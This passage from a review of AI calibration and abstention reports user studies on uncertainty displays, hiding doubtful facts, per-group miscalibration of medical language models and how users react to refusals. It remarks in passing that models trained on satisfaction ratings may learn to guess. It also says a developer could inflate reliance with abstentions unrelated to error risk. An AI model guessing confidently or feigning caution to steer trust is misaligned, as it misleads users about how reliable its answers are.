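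This limits the fourth premise, though perhaps only narrowly. Outside an experiment, people can look up a doubtful answer or ask someone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which medical AI improved diagnoses more when it came with confidence scores. People making diagnoses presumably have some knowledge of their own to rely on.

### Hedges, highlights and hidden doubts

People respond to signs of uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which roughly 200 participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it was low (5.6). The type of explanation made no difference. Do and Geyer describe earlier work in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers and improved their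 judgments.

Other attempts have been less successful. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test of three ways to discourage blind reliance. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, meaning both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision. In another experiment in the review, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

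The effect of showing uncertainty also depends on the level of detail at which it is marked. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting errors. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. Checking less is sensible if the marks are reliable, but dangerous if the AI is confidently wrong.

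Do and Geyer compared showing doubts with hiding them. They recruited 148 IBM employees, who each read four short biographies written by ChatGPT and judged whether a statement about each person was true. Human checkers had already found that 43% of the facts in the biographies were false. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | Trust in the system (1–5) | Correct judgments | Clicked the reference link |
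|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Participants trusted the system most when it hid the false facts. Participants who saw this version also made better judgments than those who saw the false facts highlighted, but their advantage over readers of the original text wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the differences in link clicks.

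These results make hiding doubts look better than it would in real use. The researchers removed or blurred only claims that human checkers had marked false, whereas an automatic detector would also remove some true ones. Participants didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, even though a mark showed where text was missing. Readers may therefore trust a system more when it hides its doubts, and hardly notice the missing information.

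### Calibration within groups

A model that is calibrated overall can still be overconfident for some groups of people, just as it can be about tax. A medical model that states 80% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero if it is right 82% of the time for nine patients in ten and only 62% of the time for the rest.

Calibration within groups rules this out. It requires that

P(correct | confidence = p, group = g) = p

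for every confidence p and every group g. It is harder to verify than overall calibration because each group needs its own large sample.

In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (April 2026) tested whether a patient's identity affects a model's accuracy and confidence. They took 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams and added one sentence to each, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Catholic". The sentence was not meant to change the right answer. Nine models answered every version. Because the medical question stayed the same, this comparison avoids the problem in the African-language study, where differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

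The table shows how the results of four of the models changed when the added sentence described the patient as homosexual. The first two changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −7.2 | −5.5 | +32% | +0.019 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −2.9 | −2.6 | +29% | +0.019 | −0.02 |
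| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −3.1 | −0.1 | +11% | +0.015 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −1.4 | −1.3 | +6% | 0.000 | 0.00 |

Describing the patient as heterosexual usually lowered accuracy less. OpenBioLLM's accuracy fell by 2.7 points and GPT-5.1's by 0.8, so part of each drop may come from adding any such sentence. Combining sexual orientation with religion sometimes lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. One biomedical model lost 5.6 points when the patient was described as both homosexual and Catholic, compared with 2.4 points for the first description alone and 1.1 for the second.

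The risk is clearest in GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell by three points while its confidence hardly changed. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed most of that drop. In one open-ended case, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. When the patient was described as homosexual, it instead diagnosed a kidney disease caused by HIV, although nothing in the case supported that diagnosis, and its confidence remained high.

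Testoni and Calixto call the overall pattern a "calibration crisis", though their evidence for lower accuracy is stronger than their evidence for worse calibration. They rely mainly on the Brier score, which also rises when a model makes more mistakes, as they acknowledge in an appendix. ECE rose by at most about two points for the models in the table, and not at all for GPT-5.1.

Their confidence measure adds some uncertainty. They sampled ten answers per question and converted the spread into a score between 0 and 1. If seven samples choose one option and three choose another, the score is 0.56, although 70% of the samples agree. Changes in ECE are therefore more informative than its level, because the score doesn't directly estimate the chance of being right.

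The size of the effect also depended on the phrasing. When the description was part of the opening sentence instead, OpenBioLLM's accuracy fell by 3.5 points, about half as much. Testoni and Calixto did not test reasoning models. They advise against simply deleting such details from patients' records, because the details can be medically relevant and a model may infer them anyway.

Ranking cases doesn't avoid the problem. Vashistha and Farahi show that a model can rank cases correctly within each of two groups and still rank them wrongly across the groups. Users can correct for this by setting a separate cutoff for each group, but only if they know which groups matter.

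### Whether abstaining earns trust

System B makes few errors, which is a good reason to rely on the answers it gives, but its user still needs answers to the other 60 questions. B would have got 53% of those right, so declining to answer them helps only if the user has another source that is more accurate on them. If that source is right 80% of the time, the user ends up with 86 right answers out of 100, compared with 70 from system A. If it is right 40% of the time, the user ends up with 62.

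There is little evidence on where users go after a model abstains. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on people who used an AI assistant for policy and development research. One user found "I don't know" very useful. Another said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google". A third wanted the assistant to suggest where the information might be, which would at least give users a better chance of finding a good source.

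People seem to dislike refusals even more than false answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 participants 18 questions with true answers, false answers and, for most groups, two or four refusals. Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals, although they recognized that the false answers were less accurate. Refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no clear difference when there were four.

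Satisfaction with single replies didn't carry over to the system as a whole, which participants rated about equally with or without refusals. However, people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so appropriate refusals may protect them most. Training models on ratings like these may teach them to guess, much as accuracy-only leaderboards do.

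Refusals also didn't make participants think the remaining answers were more accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically take caution as a sign of good judgment. But participants in this experiment had no reason to, because half of the answers given were false in every group, whether or not the system refused some questions. The study therefore can't show whether people would come to trust a system like B, whose answers really are better.

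Wolczynski and colleagues measured what people do after an AI abstains from giving advice. They analyzed 455 participants who made eight personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the decisions. The researchers told this group that the AI gave advice only when it would be useful, but they had picked the two decisions at random. The other group always received advice. All the advice was sound, and no participants learned whether their choices were right.

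The researchers counted how often participants switched to the option the AI recommended on the last two decisions. Among the roughly 30% who considered themselves most expert, abstention raised the rate from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, the rate fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but this drop was not statistically clear. When the AI gave advice every time, the self-described experts became less willing to take it, and abstention seems to have prevented that. They also found the task less tiring with abstention, although this explained only a small part of the effect. An exploratory analysis suggests that their final choices improved as well.

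Abstention did not measurably raise the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations, so their reliance changed without a clear change in trust. The AI had not become more trustworthy either, since its advice was equally sound in both groups. A developer could therefore make some users rely on a system more by adding abstentions unrelated to its risk of error.
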